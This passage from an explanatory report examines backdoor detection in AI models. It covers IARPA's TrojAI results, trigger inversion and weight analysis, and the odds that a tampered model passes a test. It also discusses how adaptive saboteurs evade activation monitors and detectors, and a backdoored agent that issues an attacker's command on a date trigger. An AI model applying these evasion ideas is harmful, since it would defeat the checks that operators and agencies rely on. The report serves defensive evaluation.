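A buyer who receives a modified version of a public model can start by subtracting the public model's weights from the modified version's, because this requires no prompts. Like any comparison with a base model, it fails if the original developer planted the backdoor. Activation matching is more flexible because the anchor need not be the model the suspect was built from. In some of the Bonn team's tests, the anchor was another model built on the same base. But two models with separate safety training also differ in how they handle sensitive requests, and the team has no formal way to distinguish those differences from tampering.

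Activation matching is also the most demanding method in the table for a large model. Each audit needs a fine-tuning run, which takes more compute as the suspect model gets larger, and the team tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, the model in the Jane Street contest, is more than 70 times larger.

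## What did the US intelligence programme on AI trojans find?

Most researchers behind the methods described so far tested them on models they had made or chosen themselves. In 2019, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop software that detects backdoors in finished models. Its tests were stricter because a separate team built the models and kept them hidden. TrojAI appears to be the largest public government effort on this problem.

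IARPA planned a two-year effort and then extended it, according to its article *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). The second phase began in 2022 and added methods for removing backdoors and more kinds of model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues set out the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026).

### Testing on hidden models

The programme assumed that an organisation has bought or downloaded a finished model and can't check how its developer trained it. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their uniforms. A saboteur could train it to treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The researchers assumed they would have the model's weights (white-box access), according to AFCEA, a military technology association.

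The evaluators planted most of the backdoors through training data. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues give the example of adding a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data of a model that reads traffic signs, and labelling each one "speed limit sign". Over the whole programme, the evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

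The programme ran in rounds, each with its own kind of model. The evaluators published one set of models so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept a second set, and often a third, on computers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST, which ran it on the second set without a network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit again roughly every 12 hours, so the evaluators used the third set to check whether teams had gradually tuned their detectors to the second.

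The evaluators called this sequestered testing. They chose it because the programme wanted automatic detectors, and a team with access to the test models could have examined them by hand. It also guards against hindsight, as a blind audit does.

The first scoring rule was cross-entropy, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. Confident mistakes are penalised heavily, so a detector that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and spent a lot of time on this instead of on detection. The programme eventually made AUROC its main measure.

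### Scores from images to language models

The table gives results from selected rounds. In all but the two language-model rounds, the AUROC is an average over only the detectors that passed a cut-off (normally 85%), so it describes good detectors rather than typical ones. The evaluators lowered the cut-off to 70% for the Windows malware round because no detector would otherwise have passed.

| Kind of model | Round | Hidden models | Detectors included | AUROC |
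|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | September 2022 | 216 | 96 | 92.4% |
| Finding objects in images | February 2023 | 185 | 10 | 89.8% |
| Smaller text models | January 2022 | 420 | 25 | 88.0% |
| Malware detection in PDF files | December 2022 | 120 | 120 | 94.8% |
| Windows malware classification | August 2024 | 462 | 5 | 72.1% |
| Game-playing agents in a grid world | August 2023 | 296 | 19 | 98.9% |
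| Simulated vehicle | October 2024 | 80 | 8 | 95.0% |
| Language models, first round | April 2024 | 12 | Best from each of four teams | 100% |
| Language models, second round | October 2024 | 136 | All submitted | Below 60% |

An AUROC of 92.4% is respectable, but if the scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of clean models would catch only about 38% of backdoored ones.

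The most realistic trigger was in a simulated vehicle that normally drove to a target and avoided an obstacle. When other moving objects flanked or followed the vehicle, it drove at the obstacle instead. The detectors did well here, though the networks were small and had a single task.

The two language-model rounds had opposite results, probably in large part because the evaluators planted the backdoors differently. In the first round, a fixed phrase triggered a fixed response. Fine-tuning made these phrases so probable that a model given the start of one often completed it. Given "mercury", for example, it would continue with "laboratory thermometer". A detector could therefore find the trigger by looking for text that the model was unusually likely to produce. The perfect scores also come from only 12 hidden models, so they are a rough estimate of how well the detectors would do on others.

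To make detection harder, the evaluators kept fixed triggers but trained models to change the meaning or tone of their answers, so there was no longer a fixed response to look for. One model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product, often one it had not seen in training.

In the second round, no detector reached an AUROC of 60%. At that level, a threshold that flags 1% of clean models would catch only 2% or 3% of backdoored ones. The cross-entropy scores were above 1.0, which is worse than giving every model a 50% chance of being backdoored, so the detectors were often confident and wrong. The evaluators had published only 11 example models for teams to learn from.

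### Detectors that learned the round

A detector can do well by learning the peculiarities of one set of models instead of general signs of a backdoor. To measure this, the evaluators ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on the models from all three rounds.

Many detectors did well only on models from the round they were built for. In the last of three rounds, one team's detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the two earlier rounds. A rival team's detectors got better at handling earlier models over time, and some of its final versions also did well on the first round's models and reasonably well on the second's. But all three rounds used the same task and similar pictures of traffic signs, so this is a mild test of whether a detector generalises. Adapting a technique from images to text took substantial extra work.

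The second team also overfitted to the published models. Three of its early detectors scored very well on them and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next version did worse on the published models but improved enough on the hidden ones to beat the round's target. Without the hidden models, the team might have kept the wrong version. Scores on the second and third sets were similar, so the evaluators found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the leaderboard.

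Detectors with good average scores also had weak spots. In the January 2022 text round, the selected detectors were right about 86% of models without one particular type of phrase trigger, but only 32% of models with it. An attacker who knew this would choose that type of trigger.

Across rounds, the model's architecture and source dataset usually mattered little, while training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data often mattered a lot. A buyer is unlikely to know those settings. The evaluators' evidence for these patterns is thin. In one image round, they had about 300 models to cover about 900 million possible combinations of the settings they studied.

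### Backdoors that work only sometimes

The evaluators normally required a planted backdoor to work nearly every time, but an attacker may not need that. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attacker can present it ten times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An unreliable backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples and leave fainter traces.

Reese and colleagues tested whether weak backdoors are harder to detect, using models that had failed to qualify for two of the rounds because their backdoors were too weak. In small question-answering models, weak backdoors were almost as easy to detect as strong ones, and the median detector lost less than 5 percentage points of AUROC.

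The result was different for language models. The evaluators tested the four detectors that had scored 100% in the first language-model round on a set that included 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The sample is small, and "less reliable" meant only that every trigger in a model worked less than 95% of the time. Even so, the result shows that a perfect score on strong backdoors does not reliably predict performance on weaker ones.

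### What the programme learned from probes and SAEs

Two smaller experiments used the interpretability methods discussed earlier. In the first, the researchers fitted difference-of-averages probes to 40 of the models trained for the first language-model round, one for each backdoor at every layer. The positive examples were prompts that ended with the trigger and led to the planted response.

At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes' median AUROC was 99.3% and the mean was 93.5%. Performance usually levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers. As a control, the researchers ended the harmless prompts with the last word of the trigger, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising that word. A probe on the raw input then did no better than guessing, but the best results in later layers did not change.

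The probes' performance depended heavily on the training method. When the planted response had always come immediately after the trigger in training, the mean of the best AUROCs was 99.8%. The probes read activations at the end of the trigger, so in this case they may partly have been detecting the model's next word. When the response could come anywhere after the trigger, an option open to a saboteur, the mean was 86.5%. Under the bell-curve assumption, a probe with that AUROC would catch only about 22% of triggered prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

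Unlike Anthropic's defection probes, these also needed examples of the trigger, so an inspector who did not know it could not have built them.

The SAE experiment found nothing. The researchers compared a clean question-answering model with one whose backdoor responded to the word "playfully", and trained an SAE with 16,384 features at each of 12 layers. They then measured how much the active features on triggered text overlapped with those on ordinary text:

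overlap = number of features active in both / number active in either

If the trigger switched on a special feature, the overlap should have fallen more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. It did fall at several layers, but it also fell with the harmless word "talkative", so the researchers could not attribute the change to the backdoor.

The test could have missed a real feature, though. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers recorded features only on neutral words elsewhere in the text, such as years and city names, so they would not have recorded one that fires only on "playfully". The result is therefore only weak evidence against SAEs, especially as it comes from one pair of models.

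### Weaknesses that nobody planted

The programme's detectors often flagged clean models. Some of these alarms may have been caused by "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model picks up from its training data without anyone intending it. For instance, a model that has seen cows mostly on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognise cows. Someone who discovers such a shortcut can use it as a trigger without tampering with the model.

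Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies buildings in satellite photographs. If it has learned to associate football pitches with schools, an army could build a pitch on a base to make the model call it a school. They propose measuring this kind of weakness by the change in the error rate when one incidental attribute Z changes and the true class Y stays the same:

effect = P(error | Z = z, Y = y) − P(error | Z = z′, Y = y)

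If the model misclassifies 40% of bases with a pitch and 10% of bases without one, the effect is 30 percentage points. The researchers tried a version of this measure on a real satellite-image model. The model's error rate on military facilities in photographs taken between 8 and 9 in the morning was very different from its error rate at other times. Calling the hour a cause assumes that it is unrelated to everything else in the picture, which may be false if satellites photograph some regions at particular times.

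To estimate how often such weaknesses might fool detectors, the evaluators took each team's best detector and counted the clean models that at least half of the teams misclassified. In nine of the first twelve numbered rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models met that threshold. In the January 2022 text round, 22 of 216 did, so a buyer who rejected every model that at least half of the detectors flagged would have rejected about one clean model in ten.

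The misjudged clean models may not have had real weaknesses. Many had received more adversarial training than other clean models. In one round, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, so the detectors may just have worked poorly on unfamiliar data.

In a more direct test, the researchers looked for triggers in clean image models. They used optimisation to design small patches that would make a model misread a traffic sign. In backdoored models, some of these patches reproduced the effect of the planted trigger. The other patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, but they were usually less reliable than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. The researchers concluded that natural and planted triggers are different kinds of weakness, and that natural ones had probably not distorted the programme's scores.

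That distinction helps when the planted backdoor is strong, but much less when a saboteur deliberately plants one that works only sometimes, because that backdoor could look like a natural weakness.

A positive result from a trojan detector is hard to interpret. It may show that a small change to the input makes the model fail, but the cause could be sabotage, carelessly chosen training data, or an adversarial example, which is an input optimised to fool an untampered model. An operator might reasonably refuse to use the model in any of these cases. Only sabotage means that the supplier or someone in the supply chain acted maliciously, and the detector's score can't be used to tell it apart from the other two.

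The same problem exists in language models, where a search for a trigger often finds an ordinary jailbreak. Yet the programme has no estimate of how common natural trojans are in these models. Its researchers found very few earlier studies, and their own language-model experiments examined planted backdoors. In those experiments, backdoored models gave the trigger word higher attention scores than a clean model did, but this helps only someone who already knows which word to check.

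### Weight analysis, trigger inversion and removal

The teams settled on two main approaches, one of which was weight analysis. It typically starts with many models known to be clean or backdoored. Software calculates statistics for each model's weights, such as their average, their largest value and the singular values of each matrix. It then trains a classifier on these statistics to tell the two groups apart and applies it to the suspect model. This method is fast and requires no prompts.

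Some versions use the weights themselves instead of summary statistics. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, moves the model's weights to different positions without changing its behaviour. This makes weights harder to compare across models, so one method sorts them first.

Weight analysis worked best on small models with a good set of reference models. It was much weaker on large models, where a backdoor changes a tiny share of the weights and spare capacity makes it harder to detect. Every language model in the programme was fine-tuned from an existing one. That should have made weight analysis easier, since a detector can examine what fine-tuning changed, but detectors in the second language-model round still performed poorly.

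Trigger inversion starts from a possible failure and searches for an input that causes it. Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach, particularly as models grew, but it takes far more computation. It is harder to apply to language models than to image classifiers, because a classifier has a fixed list of wrong answers to try, while a language model can give endlessly many harmful ones. Software can also adjust a picture's pixels smoothly, which it can't do with the separate tokens that make up a language model's input.

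The programme also tried to remove backdoors. It scored each attempt by

fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success rate removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

If a treatment cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 40% and a model's accuracy from 60% to 54%, the fidelity is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The best entry shown for the language-model round scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be sure that nothing remains. Treating every model as a precaution also makes clean models slightly worse for no benefit.

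### Have language models made detection obsolete?

In 2024, Reese, the programme's manager, told IARPA that the teams were making great strides towards showing the problem was "not an unsolvable" one. The final report is much bleaker about language models, which it calls a security crisis. It describes traditional detection methods as obsolete because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

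The evidence from the October 2024 round supports calling the methods the teams had at the time "obsolete". The word is too strong for detection in general, because Microsoft's memorisation scanner and the Bonn team's activation matching, both published in 2026, have found backdoors without the search that the report describes as infeasible.

The warning about abstract triggers still applies to both methods, however, because the scanner mainly targets fixed phrases and activation matching needs prompts close to the trigger. The methods' developers also chose most of the test models. A sequestered test on models like those in the October 2024 round would show how much progress the methods represent, and TrojAI's experience with overfitting suggests that some of their scores would fall.

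### What the programme recommends

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations analyse what could go wrong and set up a dedicated red team or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. They also advise organisations to combine several safeguards rather than rely on one, by checking where their data and models came from, filtering inputs while the model is running, protecting the systems around it, and continuing to watch for abnormal behaviour. Finally, they recommend funding research into better defences.

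One practical lesson is that a buyer should compare a model's architecture with the published design, because an attacker can hide a backdoor in the structure of the network as well as in its weights. An unexplained difference is fairly easy to spot. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. The evaluators also want common standards for testing, similar to the hidden models and public leaderboard they ran.

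A red team for language-model agents would have to test much more than TrojAI did. The programme's largest models had 9 billion parameters, and its agents were small networks that moved through simulated worlds. It did not evaluate detectors on advanced reasoning models or tool-using language models, and the researchers list both among the gaps for others to fill.

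## What is a clean test result worth against a capable adversary?

The certification bodies that TrojAI's final report recommends would give most models a clean result, because most models are clean. Some tampered models would also pass, and a capable saboteur can influence how many do.

### How much a pass lowers the chance of tampering

Suppose a buyer screens 1,000 models and someone has tampered with 10 of them. The buyer's test performs as well as Microsoft's detector did on edited neurons, flagging 91.4% of tampered models and 9.7% of clean ones.

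| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 96 | 894 | 990 |
| All | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 105 flagged models are tampered, so a flag is little more than a reason to investigate. A pass looks more useful. The 895 models that pass include 0.86 tampered models before rounding, so a pass cuts the chance of tampering from 1% to about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten saboteurs knew about the test and prepared for it, and that it catches only 10% of their models. The 10% is assumed, but it isn't extreme. The scan that ranked likely trigger tokens from a model's weights found 14 of 14 triggers when attackers hadn't prepared for it, and none when they had. Nine tampered models now pass along with the same 894 clean ones, so a model that passes has about a 1% chance of having been tampered with, the same as before the test. The buyer has still paid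 for the test and turned away 96 clean models.

In general, if d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate,

odds of tampering after a pass = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

The last factor is 0.086/0.903, or about 0.095, against unprepared saboteurs and 0.900/0.903, or almost exactly 1, against prepared ones. Against prepared saboteurs, the test flags tampered models about as often as clean ones, so its result gives the buyer almost no information, however well the test did in the laboratory.

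Buyers will rarely know whether a saboteur has prepared for the test. If a share q of tampered models come from saboteurs who have, the test misses (1 − q) × 8.6% + q × 90% of all tampered models.

| Share of tampered models prepared for the test | Chance of tampering after a pass |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.19% |
| 50% | 0.55% |
| All | 1.00% |

Even a small share of prepared saboteurs nearly doubles the remaining risk. If half of saboteurs are prepared, raising the detection rate for unprepared ones from 91.4% to 99% would lower the remaining risk only from 0.55% to 0.51%. A buyer in that position would gain far more from learning how well the test detects prepared saboteurs.

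### What failure-free trials can show

Buyers also test a model by giving it work and watching for failures. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. A buyer who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

That bound applies only to inputs like those in the trials. Suppose a trigger appears in one ordinary task in a million. The 3,000 trials then have about a 0.3% chance of including it. The bound is still correct, since the model fails on far fewer than 0.1% of ordinary tasks, but it doesn't help against a saboteur, who will supply the trigger.

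*Lazare, veni foras* reports that one of Microsoft's edited agents, a model with 8 billion parameters, never issued the attacker's command in the ordinary runs that the researchers checked, but issued it in at least 98.8% of test runs that contained the trigger. More ordinary runs would have tightened the bound on how often the model issues the command in ordinary use, but would have given no information about how often it does so when the trigger is present.

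Trying every possible trigger is hopeless, even among short strings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of three-token strings is

100,000³ = 10¹⁵

At 1,000 strings a second, testing them all would take about 32,000 years.

The number of likely triggers is much smaller than the number of possible ones, because a saboteur needs a trigger that will appear at the right time and place. A tester could try all of the roughly 7,300 dates in the next 20 years. But a saboteur who expects this can combine conditions. If the backdoor also requires a specific organisation out of 1,000 and a specific kind of task out of 50, the tester has about 365 million combinations to try.

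A tester may not need the exact trigger, though. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports tests of 21 phrases, each placed in front of prompts, on adapters trained with different numbers of poisoned examples. One phrase was the real trigger, and the others were similar references to internet standards, other technical citations, rare phrases and claims of authority. On a clean adapter, no phrase produced the bad behaviour more than 2% of the time. On an adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples, the most effective phrase produced it 53% of the time, and the top three averaged 45%. At least two of those three were not the trigger, so a tester who had guessed only the general kind of phrase would probably have noticed something wrong.

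However, the tester has to guess the kind of phrase. The same work describes narrow backdoors that respond to one phrase and almost nothing else. A tester whose list lacks that phrase would see the same near-zero scores as on a clean adapter. A saboteur who can be sure of delivering the exact phrase would therefore prefer a narrow backdoor.

### Why testing more copies does not help

Copies of a model have identical weights, whereas engines or batteries of the same design can each have their own defects, which is why manufacturers test many of them. If one copy of a model has passed 3,000 tests, giving the same tests to another 999 copies adds no evidence about the model. Giving each copy different prompts does add evidence, but no more than giving all those prompts to a single copy. Comparing the files would show whether someone had replaced one of the copies.

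A small exception is that repeating a prompt can expose a backdoor that works only some of the time, provided the prompt contains the trigger, because many models choose their words partly at random.

A good service record has the same weakness. Microsoft's researchers give the example of a backdoor triggered by the date 1 January 2027 appearing in an agent's terminal. A thousand agents with that backdoor could complete a million tasks without a failure by the end of 2026. The formula above would put their failure rate below three in a million, even though the backdoor could activate in every agent the next day.

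Shared weights also change the harm a missed backdoor can cause. Among 1,000 machines that each have a separate 0.1% chance of being defective, we would expect about one defective machine, whereas 1,000 agents running one model with a 0.1% chance of containing a backdoor would either all have it or all be free of it.

| | 1,000 independent machines | 1,000 agents running one model |
|---|---|---|
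| Average number defective | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none is | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that more than five are | less than 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all are | effectively zero | 0.1% |

The averages are the same, but an organisation that can easily cope with one defective machine may be unable to cope with losing all its agents at once. Sharing models also helps saboteurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the cost of training large models encourages people to share them, so an attacker who compromises one popular model can reach many users.

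Dividing the agents between two unrelated models would reduce the chance of losing all of them to about one in a million, on the same assumptions. It would also roughly double the chance of losing at least half. The benefit depends on the models being unrelated. If both were built from the same tampered base model or trained on the same poisoned documents, they may share the backdoor.

### The saboteur chooses the backdoor

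Published detection rates come from tests on backdoors that researchers made themselves, and often the same researchers built the detector. A saboteur may have read the papers and downloaded the code, and can choose a trigger, a planted behaviour and an insertion method that they expect the test to miss.

The 91.4% detection rate is an average over the edits in Microsoft's test set. A saboteur who has the detector can test edits privately and deliver one that passes instead of a typical one. If each attempt had an independent 8.6% chance of passing, finding one that passes would take about 12 attempts on average. Similar attempts probably pass or fail together, so the true number could be very different. Either way, a buyer who tests the delivered model once doesn't see the failed attempts.

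*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a way to screen adapters without running the model. It assumes an attacker who does not adapt and calls robustness against adaptive attackers an open problem.

A saboteur can also attack the test by increasing its false alarms, as the red team did in the UK sandbagging game. If a supplier's harmless models regularly set off alarms, a buyer would have good reason to raise the threshold.

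Researchers have trained models to evade monitors that read activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), two such monitors did little better than guessing on a model built to evade them, while a method that does not depend on activation patterns still worked. Cryptographic theory also shows that, under standard assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient test can find.

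The theory does not establish how easily a saboteur could put such a backdoor in a language model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) tests one in a far simpler kind of model. The guarantee it examines covers only a single snapshot of the model, not a log of its activations over time. Logging activations while the model is in use might therefore reveal a backdoor that an acceptance test could not, although nobody has shown this yet.

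### The costs of preparing for a test

Real saboteurs have limited access, skill and time. A test that a perfect adversary could defeat may still stop a less capable one, or force a capable one to settle for a less effective backdoor. Most security measures work this way. A door lock, for example, is useful even though an expert could pick it.

The strength of this argument depends on which limit applies. Access is a real obstacle for the neuron-editing attack, which requires permission to change the stored weights. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. However, an attacker could get access through a compromised account, storage system or development pipeline, and anyone can alter their own copy of an open model and offer it to others.

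The skill needed for this attack is falling. *Lazare, veni foras* credits an AI coding agent with discovering the attack's central idea on its own in February 2026, and the reported edit to the 8-billion-parameter model used only 23 example runs. An agency should not assume that only a few experts could carry out such an attack.

The saboteur has to finish the backdoor before delivery, but the buyer can keep the model file and retest it years later with detectors that did not exist then. This advantage is smaller if the supplier sends frequent updates, since each one is another chance to tamper, and finding a backdoor later does not undo the damage it has already caused.

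There is some direct evidence that hiding a backdoor can make it less reliable. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that checks each query while a model is in use. The detector relies on a common method for speeding up a large model, in which a small model drafts the next few words and the large one accepts or rejects them. When a trigger makes the large model behave abnormally, it accepts fewer of the drafted words, and the detector treats the drop as a warning.

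The researchers then built models to defeat the detector, assuming an attacker who knew exactly which small model the operator used. A mild attempt left the backdoor fully effective but barely affected detection, which had an AUROC of 92.0%. Stronger attempts pushed detection towards chance, but the backdoor's success rate fell to 23%, then 6%, then zero. The attackers could not evade detection by making the two models agree unusually often, because the detector flagged that as well.

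A 6% success rate would be enough for some attackers. If the trigger reached 1,000 agents that responded independently, it would succeed on about 60 of them. But the same backdoor would be nearly useless to a saboteur who needs one particular agent to fail at a specific moment.

Results differ for other detectors. Attackers who prepared for the scan of trigger tokens evaded it without making their backdoors less reliable. By contrast, *Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports that a detector for models that handle both images and text can still work against an attacker with full knowledge of it. The tests used 75 backdoored models at each strength of evasion. The backdoors kept working at least 97.5% of the time, but at one strength the detector still caught 97.5% of the models.

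The explanation that applies to probes likely accounts for these differences too. An attacker can remove a by-product of the backdoor without weakening it, but can't do the same with something the backdoor needs. How much an attacker must weaken the backdoor to evade detection therefore depends on the detector, so a test's developers have to measure this for each one rather than assume it will be a lot.

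Like other monitors, *SpecGuard* has to wait for the trigger, so it can't give a buyer a clean result before acceptance.

### Evidence that would measure an adaptive adversary

The most useful evidence would come from attackers outside the team that built the detector who have access to it, enough time to study it, and a reward for getting a working backdoor past it. Developers who attack their own detector have reason to stop once it has survived a few attempts, and they are likely to overlook the same attacks they overlooked when building it.

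*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) offers part of a design for testing against a capable adversary. An authority obtains a model from a provider to check whether the provider plants backdoors. In one experiment, the researchers assume that the provider knows the exact detection method and tries to make it fail. The experiment used image classifiers, so its numbers would not carry over to language-model agents. The researchers also acknowledge that a provider who suspects a check can deliver a clean model. An authority would therefore have to make its orders look like any other customer's.

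TrojAI tested part of this problem when its evaluators made the language-model backdoors harder to detect, and the detectors' scores fell sharply. But Reese and colleagues describe models that the evaluators had prepared for all participants, so the results do not show how well a detector would work against an attacker who had studied it and tried to beat it.

Anyone reporting such a test should give both the detection rate and the backdoor's success rate, since either can mislead on its own. A detector that catches 95% of backdoors overall still fails if it misses the most reliable kind, but it can safely miss backdoors that no longer work. A graph of detection against success would show the combinations of stealth and reliability available to a saboteur, and the attackers' hours and computing costs would show how many adversaries could carry out such attacks.

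The harmless models matter as much, because attackers who can't reduce the detection rate may still be able to raise the false-positive rate until the test is impractical. The harmless models should include some that suppliers have fine-tuned for ordinary purposes and some with odd behaviors chosen to cause false alarms.

The number of tampered models tested limits what anyone can conclude. If a detector catches all 30 models that attackers submit, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the formula for failure-free trials. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 models without a miss. But 300 models made by the same recipe would be more like copies than separate attempts, so several attacking teams with different methods would provide better evidence than one team that makes many models.

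Testers should be able to adapt as well. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* compared models on fixed sets of inputs and suggests a harder test, in which an investigator chooses each input based on earlier answers. A human auditor or an AI agent would work this way, and might find backdoors that a fixed list of prompts cannot.

The results could then replace the assumed figures in the buyer's calculation. If several independent teams tried their best to evade a detector and it still caught 60% of their working backdoors, with a false-positive rate of 9.7%, a pass would lower the chance of tampering from 1% to about 0.45%. That is a much smaller reduction than the drop to 0.1% in the first table, but the buyer could defend the number.

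## Could defence and police agencies rely on these methods to accept a model?

An agency could not safely accept a model just because these methods found nothing wrong with it, since nobody has a good measure of how often they catch a saboteur who has prepared for them. The methods could still be part of an acceptance test, the checks a buyer makes before putting a delivered system into service. Existing rules provide for some of what such a test would need, though mostly for other reasons.

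### What US defence rules require

The most detailed US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It covers operational testing, which tries a system under realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines how lethal the system is and how well it survives attack.

Several of its provisions would help against sabotage. Live-fire testing must include data poisoning. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see. The programme manager must give the test team the trained models and the developers' datasets. Testers are also expected to help write contracts that give them access to the model's architecture and weights.

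But the manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes language-model agents. The Pentagon plans to extend it when test procedures for such systems mature. The manual also defines data poisoning as manipulating the data used to train, validate or test a model, so the definition does not cover editing a few neurons in a finished model, as Microsoft's researchers did.

The manual's test procedures don't require testers to search for backdoors or inspect activations. Testers do have to assess "interpretability", but the manual uses the word to mean how well people can interpret a model's decisions, not reading its residual stream.

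A Department of Defense guidebook (2025) on testing AI during development offers guidance, not rules. In a passage on human-machine teams, it advises that test outcomes alone are insufficient because they cover too few situations. It says testers should also establish whether the machine made its decisions for valid reasons, and that developers will need to instrument the decision-making algorithms to show this. A linear probe could be one such instrument, although the passage doesn't name any.

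According to the Pentagon's test office, comprehensive testing of a complicated system is feasible only if testers can infer what happens between the points they have tried, and machine learning has no underlying theory that would let them do this. A backdoor is about the worst case for such inferences, because the saboteur has deliberately made the system behave differently at one point than at neighbouring ones.

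Autonomous weapons face an additional review under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) describes a review by senior officials before development and another before fielding. Sabotage was already a concern in the 2012 version of the directive, which listed the supply chain among the possible sources of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists reported. An agent that maintains a military supply database is not a weapon, so it would probably never reach this review.

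These rules are changing. In June 2026, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Some of those methods may be classified, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether they include a search for backdoors.

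The same memorandum calls for faster adoption, which worries some legislators. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would offset the added risk if the new directive shortened testing (Gallego, 2026).

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the weapons review into law. It would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous systems work as expected "against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Testing against adaptive adversaries is the right standard for hidden triggers, but it is expensive, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

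The tools may not be ready either. In March 2025, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA asked industry for ways to assess how vulnerable military AI is to attack. No method then existed for deployed systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025).

### What British and European rules require

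The British equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive that the UK Ministry of Defence calls the main policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. According to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an entry in a database of AI policies, the directive requires the ministry's AI to comply with the law and with five principles, including reliability and human responsibility. It also gives guidance on quality, safety, security and assurance. The entry doesn't mention any search for hidden behaviour. A second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, has not been available to the general public.

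The EU AI Act of 2024 has the most specific rules for police. The Act treats certain law-enforcement uses as high-risk, such as assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will commit a crime. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and allow for human oversight.

Article 15 of the Act requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (manipulation of the training data) and model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components used in training). A company that builds a police system on a downloaded model therefore has to consider whether somebody altered that model first. The Act doesn't specify how to check for tampering, so a supplier could comply without running a probe or comparing weights.

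The article's main weakness for this purpose is that it requires systems to resist "unauthorised third parties", whereas the saboteur may be the supplier or one of its employees. For most of the law-enforcement uses on the list, the supplier also carries out the conformity assessment, so a dishonest supplier would be certifying its own model.

Where the Act requires an outside assessor, the assessor can obtain a model's parameters only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Someone looking for a hidden trigger would want the parameters from the start, because a backdoor is designed to pass the other checks.

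The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it doesn't help a defence ministry buying a weapon or an intelligence tool. The exclusion ends if somebody later uses the same system for policing. The high-risk duties depend on what a system is used for, not on how much harm it could do if compromised. An agent that only administers a police force's servers may therefore fall outside the law-enforcement list, even if it could delete every case file on them.

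The Act as adopted set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. A force signing a contract now shouldn't assume its supplier has already met them.

British police have less specific guidance. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2023) commits forces to using AI in ways that are lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. A force could cite the principle of robustness as a reason to test for backdoors, but the covenant gives no procedure for doing so.

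### A supplier's influence as a security risk

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 raised the question of whether a supplier can be a threat without tampering with anything. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

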